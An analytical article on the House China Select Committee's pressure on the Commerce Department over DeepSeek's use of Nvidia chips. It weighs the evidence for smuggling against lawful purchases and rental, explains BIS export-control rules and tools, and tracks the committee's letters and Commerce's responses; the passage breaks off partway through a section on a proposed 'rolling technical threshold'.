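# House China Select Committee pressure on the Commerce Department over DeepSeek and chip smuggling

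## What Congress can ask of the agency that polices chip exports

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party is chaired by John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican. In April 2025 it reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek ran on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, some of them under US export controls. It has since pressed the Commerce Department to stop such chips from reaching China. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls.

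DeepSeek is a Hangzhou AI company that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. Its V3 model of December 2024 and its R1 model of January 2025 came close to the best American systems of the time, and DeepSeek reported training V3 on only 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. The US had spent two years trying to prevent such a result with export controls, so legislators faced two unwelcome explanations. One was that Chinese engineers could manage without the best chips. The other, and the only one an enforcement agency could fix, was that DeepSeek had more and better chips than it admitted.

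### The Select Committee's powers

The House created the committee in January 2023 through *H. Res. 11* (2023). The committee may investigate and recommend policy, but it has "no authority to take legislative action on any bill or resolution". In most other respects it has the powers of a standing committee, the permanent kind that drafts laws. The House renewed it in January 2025 for two more years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025), its remit now covers recommendations on countering Chinese Communist Party threats, and it can subpoena testimony and documents.

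The *Rules of the Select Committee* for the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party let its chair, Moolenaar, issue a subpoena alone, but a formal committee report needs a majority vote. If the committee sent a letter when it could have issued a subpoena, that was therefore the chair's decision, not the result of a failed vote.

Its tools, from the weakest to the strongest, are these:

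1. A public report obliges nobody to do anything. It works through publicity, and so it is worth about as much as the evidence in it.
2. A letter asks an official or a company to act, or to answer questions by a date. The recipient has no legal duty to reply. Agencies usually do, because Congress sets their budgets.
3. A document request is a letter with a list of records attached, and a company may refuse it. BIS has less room to refuse when the records are licence files: the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 obliges it to give them to any committee "of appropriate jurisdiction" whose chair or senior minority member asks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee plainly qualifies. A panel without legislative jurisdiction has a weaker claim.
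4. In a transcribed interview a witness answers questions in private, and a stenographer takes down every word. The witness comes voluntarily, can decline a question, and usually takes no oath, though lying to congressional investigators is a crime either way.
5. A subpoena creates a legal duty to hand over documents or to testify, including in a sworn deposition. If the recipient still refuses, the House has to vote to hold that person in contempt and then turn to the Justice Department or a court.
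6. Legislation is the only tool that can force BIS to change a rule, and the Select Committee cannot move a bill itself.

A subpoena has more force against Nvidia than against Commerce. The Justice Department, which is part of the same administration as Commerce, has long declined to prosecute officials who withhold material because the president claims executive privilege, a protection Nvidia doesn't have.

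The Select Committee has to hand its proposals for new laws to the standing committees. The House Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls, and it advanced a set of export-control bills, some of them on advanced chips, the day before the hearing covered in Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). A bill must then pass both chambers and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

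The committee's reports and proposals are due by 31 December 2026, and House subpoenas lapse when this Congress ends a few days later. In December 2026, with the committee taking testimony on the Singapore company Megaspeed, a reluctant witness has good reason to delay unless the next House renews the committee.

### BIS and its instruments

BIS is a small agency. Its fiscal 2026 budget is $235 million, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). The administration had requested $303 million in the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). GAO, Congress's auditing office, counted 585 funded positions at BIS in fiscal 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan.

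Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that the bureau's enforcement unit has $122 million, 299 positions and 25 officials stationed abroad (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The unit includes the Office of Export Enforcement, whose special agents investigate suspected violations. Kessler said its staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". He was asking for money and so had reason to say this, but 25 officials is a low number to cover every country outside the United States. For comparison, Nvidia's licensed sales to China of one generation of chips came to $2.4 billion in one quarter of 2026, about twenty times the unit's annual budget.

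BIS may get more money in fiscal 2027. The administration has requested $450 million, enough to raise the enforcement unit to 669 positions and its overseas staff to 65. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, would provide $414.2 million if enacted.

BIS has several instruments, which differ in speed and reach. A rule binds everyone and can take effect quickly, because the 2018 act lets BIS skip the public notice and comment required of most agencies. BIS published its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China on the day it took effect. An "is informed" letter is faster still. BIS uses it to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a named product, customer or destination, and need not announce this to anyone else. BIS used such letters to stop Nvidia's sales of the A100 and H100 in August 2022, some weeks before the general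 rule, and of the H20 in April 2025.

When a product needs a licence, BIS reviews each application with other departments, including Defense and State. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant makes an exceptional case, while "case-by-case review" starts without that presumption. The difference is large in practice. Licence records that House Foreign Affairs released in November 2026 show that BIS approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that exporters had applied to send to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). It is unclear how many of the approved chips arrived.

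The Entity List names customers to whom nobody may ship controlled US technology without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Being listed does real damage to a large, well-known company but much less to a smuggler, who can register a new shell company in an afternoon.

To find out whether chips are at the location listed in the paperwork, BIS relies mainly on end-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer's site. The host government must consent to the visit, and chips the official sees there may be gone a month later.

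BIS can impose civil penalties for violations. By Kessler's figures, these rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The cases he named were a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, $95 million from Cadence over chip-design software, and $36 million from Bosch over micro-electronics and automotive software. None of them concerned AI chips, and the only AI-chip case in his statement was criminal. BIS cannot prosecute, so it refers crimes to the Justice Department. In that case, its agents had helped to obtain an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia.

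The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sometimes carries out decisions made by others. In November 2026 it issued a rule on remote access to chips. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies seldom attribute their own rules to others in this way. The January 2026 rule also followed a decision that President Trump had already announced. Kessler may therefore lack the power to reverse such a policy when a legislator presses him to do so.

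### Which chips, and from what date

BIS rates a chip mainly by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. The bureau has also set limits on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and with its memory.

Nvidia has twice built products to fit under these limits. The first general rule, of October 2022, covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia gave the H800 the computing speed of the H100 but slower links. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the rule so that slower links no longer exempted a chip. Nvidia then built the H20, which computes far more slowly but has fast memory, which helps in running a finished model. BIS imposed a licence requirement on that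 chip too, but later relented.

| Nvidia chip | Restricted for China since | Terms in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | August 2022 by letter, October 2022 by general rule | Licence; same review as the H200 if the chip was on sale in the US in January 2026 |
| H800 | October 2023 | Licence |
| H20 | April 2025 | Licence; BIS began to grant them in August 2025 |
| H200 | Its launch in November 2023 | Licence; case-by-case review since 15 January 2026 |
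| Blackwell (B200 and similar data-centre chips) | Its launch in 2024 | Licence; presumption of denial |

The H200 terms are the most complicated. Under BIS's rule in the Federal Register (2026), chips qualify for case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A B200, at about 36,000, is well above the TPP limit. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order and that total shipments to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each batch. The buyer must screen its cloud customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places.

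The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in, say, Malaysia, the presumption of denial still applies.

A licence does not guarantee delivery, either. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200 and put a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States, but Beijing then restricted imports. According to Reuters reporting carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Chinese approval. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so it counts those chips as already exported. Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, and did not explain why.

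### Lawful purchase, smuggling and rental

A statement that a Chinese company "has" or "uses" a given number of Nvidia chips can describe four different situations, only one of which is smuggling.

The company may have bought the chips before any control applied. A Chinese firm that stocked up on A100s in 2021 broke no US rule and may keep using them. There was hardly time to do this with the H100, because Nvidia reached full production only in September 2022, after BIS had sent its letter.

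DeepSeek may have bought chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the export controls then in force. Such sales were lawful for the H800 until October 2023 and for the H20 until April 2025. Members of Congress can reasonably object that these sales defeat the purpose of the controls. In that case the remedy is a tighter rule, because Nvidia would have committed no offence that an enforcement agent could investigate.

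Smuggling is the deliberate diversion of a controlled chip to a user or country that the rules do not allow, typically through a front company or a reseller in a third country. To show it, an investigator must establish the chip's model, the date of the sale and the absence of a licence. Sometimes the model alone is strong evidence, as with a Blackwell server in mainland China, because BIS has always controlled those chips. An H100 is almost as strong evidence for the years before 2026. An H800 is not evidence of smuggling without an invoice to date the sale. An H200 was good evidence until January 2026, but investigators must now check the licence records as well.

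Remote access is the hardest of the four to place. A Chinese company rents computing time in a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia, and the chips never enter China. Under the rule of November 2026, as summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power in total. That is about 760 H100s, a small cluster for AI training. Data centres that already provide such a service have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Because of the risk of diversion, BIS also extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States.

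The legal position before 19 November 2026 is in dispute. The new rule includes assertions about the status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers, which Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises companies on export controls, calls "significant but contestable". An investigator who finds that a Chinese company rented Nvidia chips abroad in 2024 or 2025 therefore cannot be sure that the rental broke the rules, and no court has yet had to decide the question.

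## Checking the claim that DeepSeek used smuggled chips

The Select Committee made its allegation in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report that Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, released on 16 April 2025. Most of the report covers the committee's findings that DeepSeek's app sends Americans' data to China, censors its answers to suit the Chinese government, and very probably owes some of its ability to copying from American models. The chip finding takes up about two pages, in which the committee wrote that DeepSeek's model "appears to be powered by" advanced Nvidia chips and "reportedly" uses tens of thousands that are "currently restricted from export" to China.

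The committee's sentence about "currently restricted" chips can be true even if DeepSeek never broke a rule. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the Trump administration had told it on 9 April that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, a step that Huot-Marchand (2025) discusses in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*. The committee published a week later, so any H20 that DeepSeek had bought lawfully in the previous year was by then a "currently restricted" chip.

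The committee relied on published material for this finding. It took the number of chips from a newsletter by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry analysis firm, and the accounts of smuggling from news stories. Its unpublished sources, mainly Chinese company records and a letter from OpenAI, support other parts of the report.

Some of the published material is weaker than the committee made it sound. The committee wrote that Singapore had charged three people in connection with the illegal export of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The headline of the Reuters story it cites is more cautious, describing the charge as fraud and attributing the link to Nvidia chips to the media. In another story the committee cites, a Singaporean minister said only that the servers in the case may contain Nvidia chips, and none of this establishes that any server reached DeepSeek.

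The committee also pointed to Nvidia's accounts. In January 2022 China provided 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue and Singapore less than 5 per cent. After the export controls, Singapore's share overtook China's, yet chips physically shipped to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent of revenue. The committee asked whether Chinese customers were diverting the chips that were billed to Singapore but shipped elsewhere. They may have been, but Nvidia assigned revenue by billing location, so Singapore's share could also include servers that a company paid for from a Singapore office and installed in, for example, Texas.

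On export controls, the committee recommended more money for BIS, controls on the H20 and on remote access, and rewards for whistleblowers. It wanted chipmakers to track their end users, and BIS to scrutinise exports to places such as Singapore. It also proposed that BIS license restricted chips for high-risk countries only if the chips can verify their location. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* summed up the advice as strengthening controls while preparing for them to fail. Several of these proposals make sense whether or not DeepSeek smuggled anything, especially restricting the H20, which addresses lawful sales.

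### How "may have been" became "were"

The committee's Democrats and Republicans announced the report separately but in almost the same words. The Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) and the Republicans' *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) both state, in the same sentence, that DeepSeek had reportedly used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may have been obtained" in breach of export controls. Both put that sentence under the heading "Illicit Chip Procurement", which expresses much more certainty than the sentence does.

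Nine days later, the committee dropped the hedges in its weekly recap, *The Select* (2025). It said the report revealed that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek, which had acquired them "via shell companies and third-party vendors". The report names no shell company that supplied DeepSeek with chips, and the recap offers no new evidence. The committee also claimed that it had called for tighter end-use checks and the blacklisting of shell entities, but the report recommends neither.

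Later letters to Commerce also made stronger claims than the report had. In July 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote that its April report had "detailed" how H20 chips "directly enabled" the development of R1. The report lists H20s among DeepSeek's probable chips but does not connect them with R1's development. By January 2026 Moolenaar was citing the report for the statement that DeepSeek "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China". A Commerce official who read only the later letters would think the committee had established in April 2025 something that it had only suspected.

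### Sorting the 60,000 chips

The estimate comes from Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in the SemiAnalysis newsletter article *DeepSeek Debates*. They "believe" DeepSeek has access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. They also wrote that the hedge fund High-Flyer bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021. The committee broke the total down by model, and the export control dates given earlier show which chips DeepSeek could have bought lawfully.

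| Chip | Estimated number | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence | Lawful purchase possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until August 2022 | Yes; High-Flyer bought in 2021 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 | Yes, if DeepSeek bought before then |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 | Yes; the estimate dates from January 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Practically never | No |

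So DeepSeek could have bought 50,000 of the estimated 60,000 chips lawfully. Only the other 10,000, the H100s, would support a smuggling charge. If DeepSeek acquired all its H800s after October 2023, that number rises to 20,000, but nobody has published the purchase dates.

Counting chips understates the importance of the H100s. On BIS's measure of performance, an H100 or H800 scores about 15,800, an A100 about 5,000 and an H20 about 2,400. The H100s are a sixth of the chips but roughly 36 per cent of the computing power by that measure. If DeepSeek has them, they add substantially to the computing power it could legally obtain.

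The evidence that DeepSeek has H100s is thin. In the free part of their newsletter, Patel and colleagues give no source for the H100s and refer readers to another SemiAnalysis product for detail. They also don't present smuggling as the main explanation for DeepSeek's large stock of chips. They complain instead that the rules were slow: "The lag in export controls is the key". Their phrase "access to" might include some rented chips, although they believe that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. High-Flyer shares the chips and uses some of them for trading, so the committee went further than its source when it wrote that DeepSeek had been "developed using" over 60,000 chips.

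Wccftech's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* relayed a higher figure from the head of an AI company. If true, it would have meant five times as many banned chips. Patel and colleagues corrected the claim, noting that 50,000 Hopper chips are not the same as 50,000 H100s. The committee deserves some credit for using the lower estimate.

### What 2,048 chips could do in 57 days

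DeepSeek's own account of its hardware is much more modest. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) the company stated that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, one GPU-hour being one chip working for one hour. Its cluster had 2,048 of them:

2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours ≈ 57 days

Many people found this hard to believe. Meta had used 39.3 million GPU-hours, 14 times as many, for its Llama 3.1 models, according to Sherwood News' *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* (2025). Most of that difference comes from how much arithmetic the models do for each token (a word or piece of a word). The largest Llama 3.1 model uses all 405 billion of its parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, for every token. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion, so it needs about an eleventh of the arithmetic.

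The figure can be tested against the hardware too. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek attributed 2.664 million GPU-hours to this main stage of training. Each chip therefore had to perform about 340 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of an H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers, which well-run clusters can achieve. DeepSeek also did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes faster. So 2,048 H800s could have trained V3 in the stated time without any undisclosed chips.

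This does not clear DeepSeek of smuggling. An H100 computes at the same speed as an H800, so the company would have reported about the same number of hours if it had used H100s and called them H800s. It describes at length how its engineers worked around slow communication between chips, which is less of a problem with H100s. I think this is only weak evidence that it told the truth, because good engineers would also try to save communication time on faster links.

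The figure also covers only the official training run. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and trial runs of designs and data. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost $5.576 million, while Patel and colleagues are confident that DeepSeek and High-Flyer have spent well over $500 million on hardware. DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January 2025, did not state how much computing the model took. In the version that *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $294,000, on 512 H800s. Serving millions of users is an additional cost. DeepSeek could therefore have trained V3 as it said and still have used 10,000 smuggled H100s for something else.

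### The letter to Nvidia

On the day of the report, the committee sought Nvidia's sales information to help check the claim. It wrote to the company asking it to identify, by 30 April, buyers of more than 499 chips since 2020 in 11 Asian countries. When it announced the letter, the committee said it wanted to examine "whether and how" Nvidia's chips had ended up with DeepSeek, which was still an open question.

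A customer list was the right thing to ask for, because investigators could compare it with where the chips were supposed to be. But a smuggler can split an order among several front companies and stay below 500 chips at each. Nvidia also sells many chips to server makers, whose own customers would not appear on Nvidia's list.

Nvidia responded publicly that "we follow the government's directions to the letter" and listed its contributions to American jobs, tax revenue and trade. Its claim of compliance is about its own sales, so it could be true even if a reseller smuggled H100s to DeepSeek. Nvidia later gave the committee documents about its relationship with DeepSeek, but Moolenaar has quoted nothing from them that shows who bought H100s.

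### The stronger case: Blackwell

Later evidence concerns Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which BIS has controlled from the start, so the date of purchase no longer matters.

In a June 2025 Reuters story, which the advocacy group ARI cited to Commerce, a US official accused DeepSeek of evading export controls. The first detailed account came on 10 December 2025, in The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*. Six unnamed people told The Information that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. In their account, the smugglers installed servers in data centres in countries allowed to buy them, then took the servers apart and brought the pieces into China. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the companies that develop such equipment inspected the servers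 and passed them before they were taken apart. If so, the method defeats the kind of site visit BIS relies on.

Nvidia replied that it had seen no "substantiation" and had received no tips about "phantom datacenters". In the statement quoted in Stocktwits' *Nvidia Denies Claims Of DeepSeek Using Banned Blackwell AI Chips*, it called such smuggling "far-fetched" but said it pursues every tip. Nvidia said it didn't know of the scheme, which falls short of denying that it happened. A scheme designed to deceive Nvidia would leave the company unaware of it.

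Later that month, Moolenaar (2025) cited the story in a letter to Commerce about the H200. His footnote cited Bloomberg's summary of a report in The Information, which was based on six unnamed sources. That is very indirect sourcing for a committee chair who can issue subpoenas on his own.

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official supported the allegation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had got the chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). Nvidia declined to comment, and neither Commerce nor DeepSeek responded. The official may have seen intelligence that no journalist or legislator has. But others cannot check an unnamed official's claim without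 the evidence, and the official's information may partly have come from the same people who spoke to The Information.

Technical evidence followed in November 2026. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published an analysis of models that Chinese companies had released for anyone to download, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The method works roughly like this:

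1. Before training, a chip fills a new model with random numbers. It divides the job among many parallel threads, and their number depends on the type of chip.
2. Training changes these numbers but leaves traces of some of them in the finished model.
3. DePue's group searched for the random seed and thread count that best reproduce the traces, and matched the result to a type of chip.

Six models that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies have released since April 2026 matched Blackwell chips, while the companies' earlier models matched Hopper. For two of the six, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the group repeated the test on physical Blackwell chips and confirmed the match.

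This is the best evidence so far, because anyone with the skill can download the models and try to reproduce the result. But Unemployment Labs says the result supports "without proving" the inference that the models were also trained on Blackwells. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, adds that the group ruled out an AMD chip for only one model, and that the traces cannot show where the chips were or who owned them. Only the unnamed sources say the chips were in China. DeepSeek might instead have rented Blackwells in a country such as Malaysia, and the legality of doing so before November 2026 is disputed.

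None of this confirms the April 2025 claim. The match between DeepSeek's earlier models and Hopper doesn't show which chips the company used, because the H100, the H800 and the H20 are all Hopper chips. If DeepSeek smuggled Blackwells in 2025, it may also have smuggled H100s in 2023, but that possibility only justifies looking for evidence such as invoices.

### Nvidia's technical help

The committee's most substantial original evidence concerns Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek rather than smuggled chips. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 28 January 2026, Moolenaar quoted Nvidia's records to support strict enforcement of the new H200 rule (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). He wrote that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently on H800s, and that Nvidia had proposed offering DeepSeek's model as a ready-made package for business customers. Nellis (2026)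 reported the letter under the headline *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*.

Moolenaar attributes DeepSeek's gains to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", and says that Nvidia staff boasted internally that V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". Both phrases appear word for word in DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024, where they describe DeepSeek's own work, so Nvidia's employees seem to have been quoting a public paper. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) nevertheless presented the first phrase as Nvidia's. These two quotations don't show how much Nvidia contributed, though the records may well contain better evidence. For the same reason, they don't independently confirm that DeepSeek used H800s.

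Even if Nvidia helped DeepSeek extensively, advising a customer on lawfully purchased chips is not smuggling. US law restricts some technical support, such as help to foreign military intelligence, but Moolenaar did not accuse Nvidia of breaking those rules. He conceded that DeepSeek "was not on any U.S. blacklist" at the time, that no public information identified it as a military contractor, and that Nvidia gave it the "standard technical support" a legitimate customer would receive.

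His complaint was about policy. Nvidia had weakened the H800 to comply with US limits meant to hold back Chinese AI, and its engineers then helped DeepSeek work around the chip's limitations. He argued that no exporter can promise that a Chinese customer is purely civilian, since Chinese military bodies have reportedly adopted DeepSeek's models. A legislator can reasonably ask for a stricter rule on those grounds. However, the link between Nvidia's help and the military is looser than it sounds, because any army can download DeepSeek's models for free.

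Nvidia's defence, as Moolenaar quotes it, is that it works with DeepSeek "to promote the [AI] ecosystem flywheel and improve NVIDIA's products". Developers who build on Nvidia chips attract other developers to the chips, and Nvidia learns from the problems they have. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told CNN in July 2025 that "we don't have to worry" about military use. The commercial argument is a good answer to a charge of lawbreaking, but it doesn't address Moolenaar's objection that what is good for Nvidia's products may also be good for China's.

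### How good the evidence is for each claim

The grades below are "strong" if outsiders can check the main evidence or the party concerned supplied it, "moderate" if the evidence comes from more than one source but leaves an important gap, and "weak" if the evidence is mostly one party's belief or inference.

| Claim | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek has had access to tens of thousands of Nvidia chips | Estimate by Patel and colleagues; DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's known clusters account for about 12,000 | Moderate |
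| Most of those chips were illegal to sell to China when DeepSeek got them | None; the estimate points the other way | Unsupported |
| DeepSeek had about 10,000 smuggled H100s | The same estimate, with no published source for the H100s | Weak |
| The chips came through Singapore or shell companies | A fraud case and Nvidia's billing figures | Weak |
| DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek's own statement, which fits the arithmetic | Moderate |
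| DeepSeek used Blackwells to make its V4 models | Unemployment Labs' analysis, the official quoted by Reuters, The Information's sources | Strong for use in creating the models, moderate for training |
| Smugglers brought those Blackwells into China | The Information's six sources; the official placed the chips in China but did not explain how they got there | Moderate |
| Nvidia gave DeepSeek technical help | Nvidia's records, as quoted by Moolenaar | Strong that it helped, weak on how much the help mattered |
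| Nvidia knowingly took part in smuggling to DeepSeek | None | Unsupported |

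## Asking Commerce to act, and checking whether it did

Between January 2025 and August 2026, Moolenaar wrote at least seven letters to the administration about AI chips and China, the first jointly with Krishnamoorthi. Most are about chips that Nvidia sold, or wanted to sell, openly, and only the August 2026 letter is mainly about diversion. Senators from both parties also wrote to BIS about diversion that summer.

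No written reply from Commerce to any of these letters appears to be public, and Moolenaar's later letters mention neither a reply nor a briefing. But he usually asked for briefings, so Commerce may have answered him privately.

| Date | Who asked, and for what | What Commerce then did | Can the request have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi: consider controlling the H20 | Required a licence from 9 April | Possibly, but officials were already considering it |
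| 18 July 2025 | Moolenaar: explain the H20's return by 8 August | Began to grant H20 licences in August | No, he opposed the sales |
| 25 August 2025 | Moolenaar: adopt a "rolling technical threshold" | Chose fixed limits in January 2026 | No |
| 12 December 2025 | Moolenaar: explain the H200 decision by 15 January | Published the H200 rule on 15 January | No, he opposed the sales |
| 14 January 2026 | Moolenaar: explain how a memory shortage affects H200 licences | Nothing publicly known | – |
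| 28 January 2026 | Moolenaar: tighten the H200 rule's limits on military users; restrict Chinese AI models in the US | Nothing publicly known | – |
| 8 June 2026 | Senators Banks and Kim: stop Chinese subsidiaries ordering custom chips | Tightened the rule for contract chipmakers on 19 November | Possibly |
| 17 July 2026 | Senator Warren: hand over records on the same gap | Same rule | Possibly |
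| 6 August 2026 | Moolenaar: confirm that contract chipmakers must still check customers | Same rule | Possibly |

### Who got the H20 restricted?

The H20 is the easiest case to check because the committee has claimed a sequence of events and Nvidia has published the dates. NVIDIA (2025) told investors that it was notified of the April ban on 9 April, a week before the committee's DeepSeek report came out. Officials added on 14 April that the restriction would last indefinitely, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Yet in July 2025 the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) stated that the ban "closely followed" the report. The report can't have caused the ban unless officials saw a draft, and nobody has said that they did.

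There is a stronger case that the January letter influenced policy. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked National Security Advisor Michael Waltz to consider controlling the H20 as part of a wider review of export controls, and the government imposed controls on the chip ten weeks later. But as Alper noted in covering the letter, Reuters had reported on the day they wrote it that the administration was already considering curbs on the H20. The letter was also about DeepSeek, whereas officials told Nvidia they were acting because of the risk that H20s would end up in Chinese supercomputers. At most, the White House learned from the letter that a step it was already considering would have support from both parties.

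Commerce's leaders agreed that there was a problem. At his confirmation hearing, also on 29 January, Lutnick said that DeepSeek had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and found ways around the controls. He wanted China to stop "using our tools to compete with us", a line Moolenaar later quoted back to him. Kessler told a House panel in June that chip smuggling was happening.

On 13 May, BIS issued guidance to help exporters recognise diversion. Its warning signs included customers who began buying advanced chips only after the October 2022 controls, and data centres that could not show they had enough power and cooling for their orders. Such guidance adds no licence requirement, but an exporter who ignores a warning sign will find it harder to claim ignorance later. The timing probably had more to do with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden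 administration, than with the committee's request four weeks earlier for more scrutiny of such sales. BIS announced on the same day that it would not enforce the rule, which companies would have had to start complying with two days later.

### The H20 comes back

In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that it would apply to sell the H20 to China again. Lutnick publicly defended allowing the sales, saying that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that it was better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia similarly argued that if it left the market, Huawei would get both the revenue and the developers. The administration also linked the decision to its trade talks with China over rare-earth magnets.

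Moolenaar replied on 18 July in a letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2025). He argued that the H20 should be compared with what Chinese factories could make in quantity, rather than with better American chips. He asked for a briefing on eight topics, including how many H20s Commerce expected to export and to whom, what had changed since April, and how BIS would keep the chips from the Chinese military. The questions were good because an official could hardly answer them without giving a number, a name or a reason. But BIS began to grant licences at about the time of his deadline.

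Under US rules, a cluster of about 4,550 H20s counts as a supercomputer, and exporters need a licence to supply chips for one in China. In the letter, Moolenaar wrote that Tencent had almost certainly used a cluster of that size to train a model. If so, supplying the chips may have broken this rule, even though H20s were otherwise lawful to sell. BIS could have investigated without changing any policy, but none of the eight topics covers whether it was doing so.

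### The rolling technical threshold

On 25 August 2025 Moolenaar made a detailed counter-proposal for a "rolling technical threshold" that would limit both the quality and the quantity of computing power China could buy (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

For quality, American companies could sell a chip to China only if it was at most marginally better than the best chip China makes at a "commercially relevant scale". BIS would compare the chips on four measures it already uses: TPP, performance for a given chip area, the speed of links between chips, and memory bandwidth. US intelligence agencies would reassess each year what China can make. For quantity, China's own chips and the American chips sold to it could together provide no more than 10 per cent of US computing power.

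The proposal has an advantage over a limit tied to American technology, which loosens whenever Nvidia releases a better chip. Suppose BIS let China buy any chip with up to half the performance of the best American one. When Nvidia launched the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, the limit would have risen to 18,000, enough to allow the H200 at 15,800. Moolenaar's limit would rise only when Chinese factories improved. In the meantime, American companies could "retain market share", as he put it in a speech covered in Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). Chinese developers do seem to need the chips. Moolenaar cited a Financial Times report that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips and failed. The cap on total computing power would stop a buyer from making up for slow chips by ordering more of them.

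The trouble starts when one tries to apply it. Moolenaar's letter treats Huawei's Ascend 910C as China's leading chip, so that is the natural benchmark. The chips' approximate specifications are:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 |

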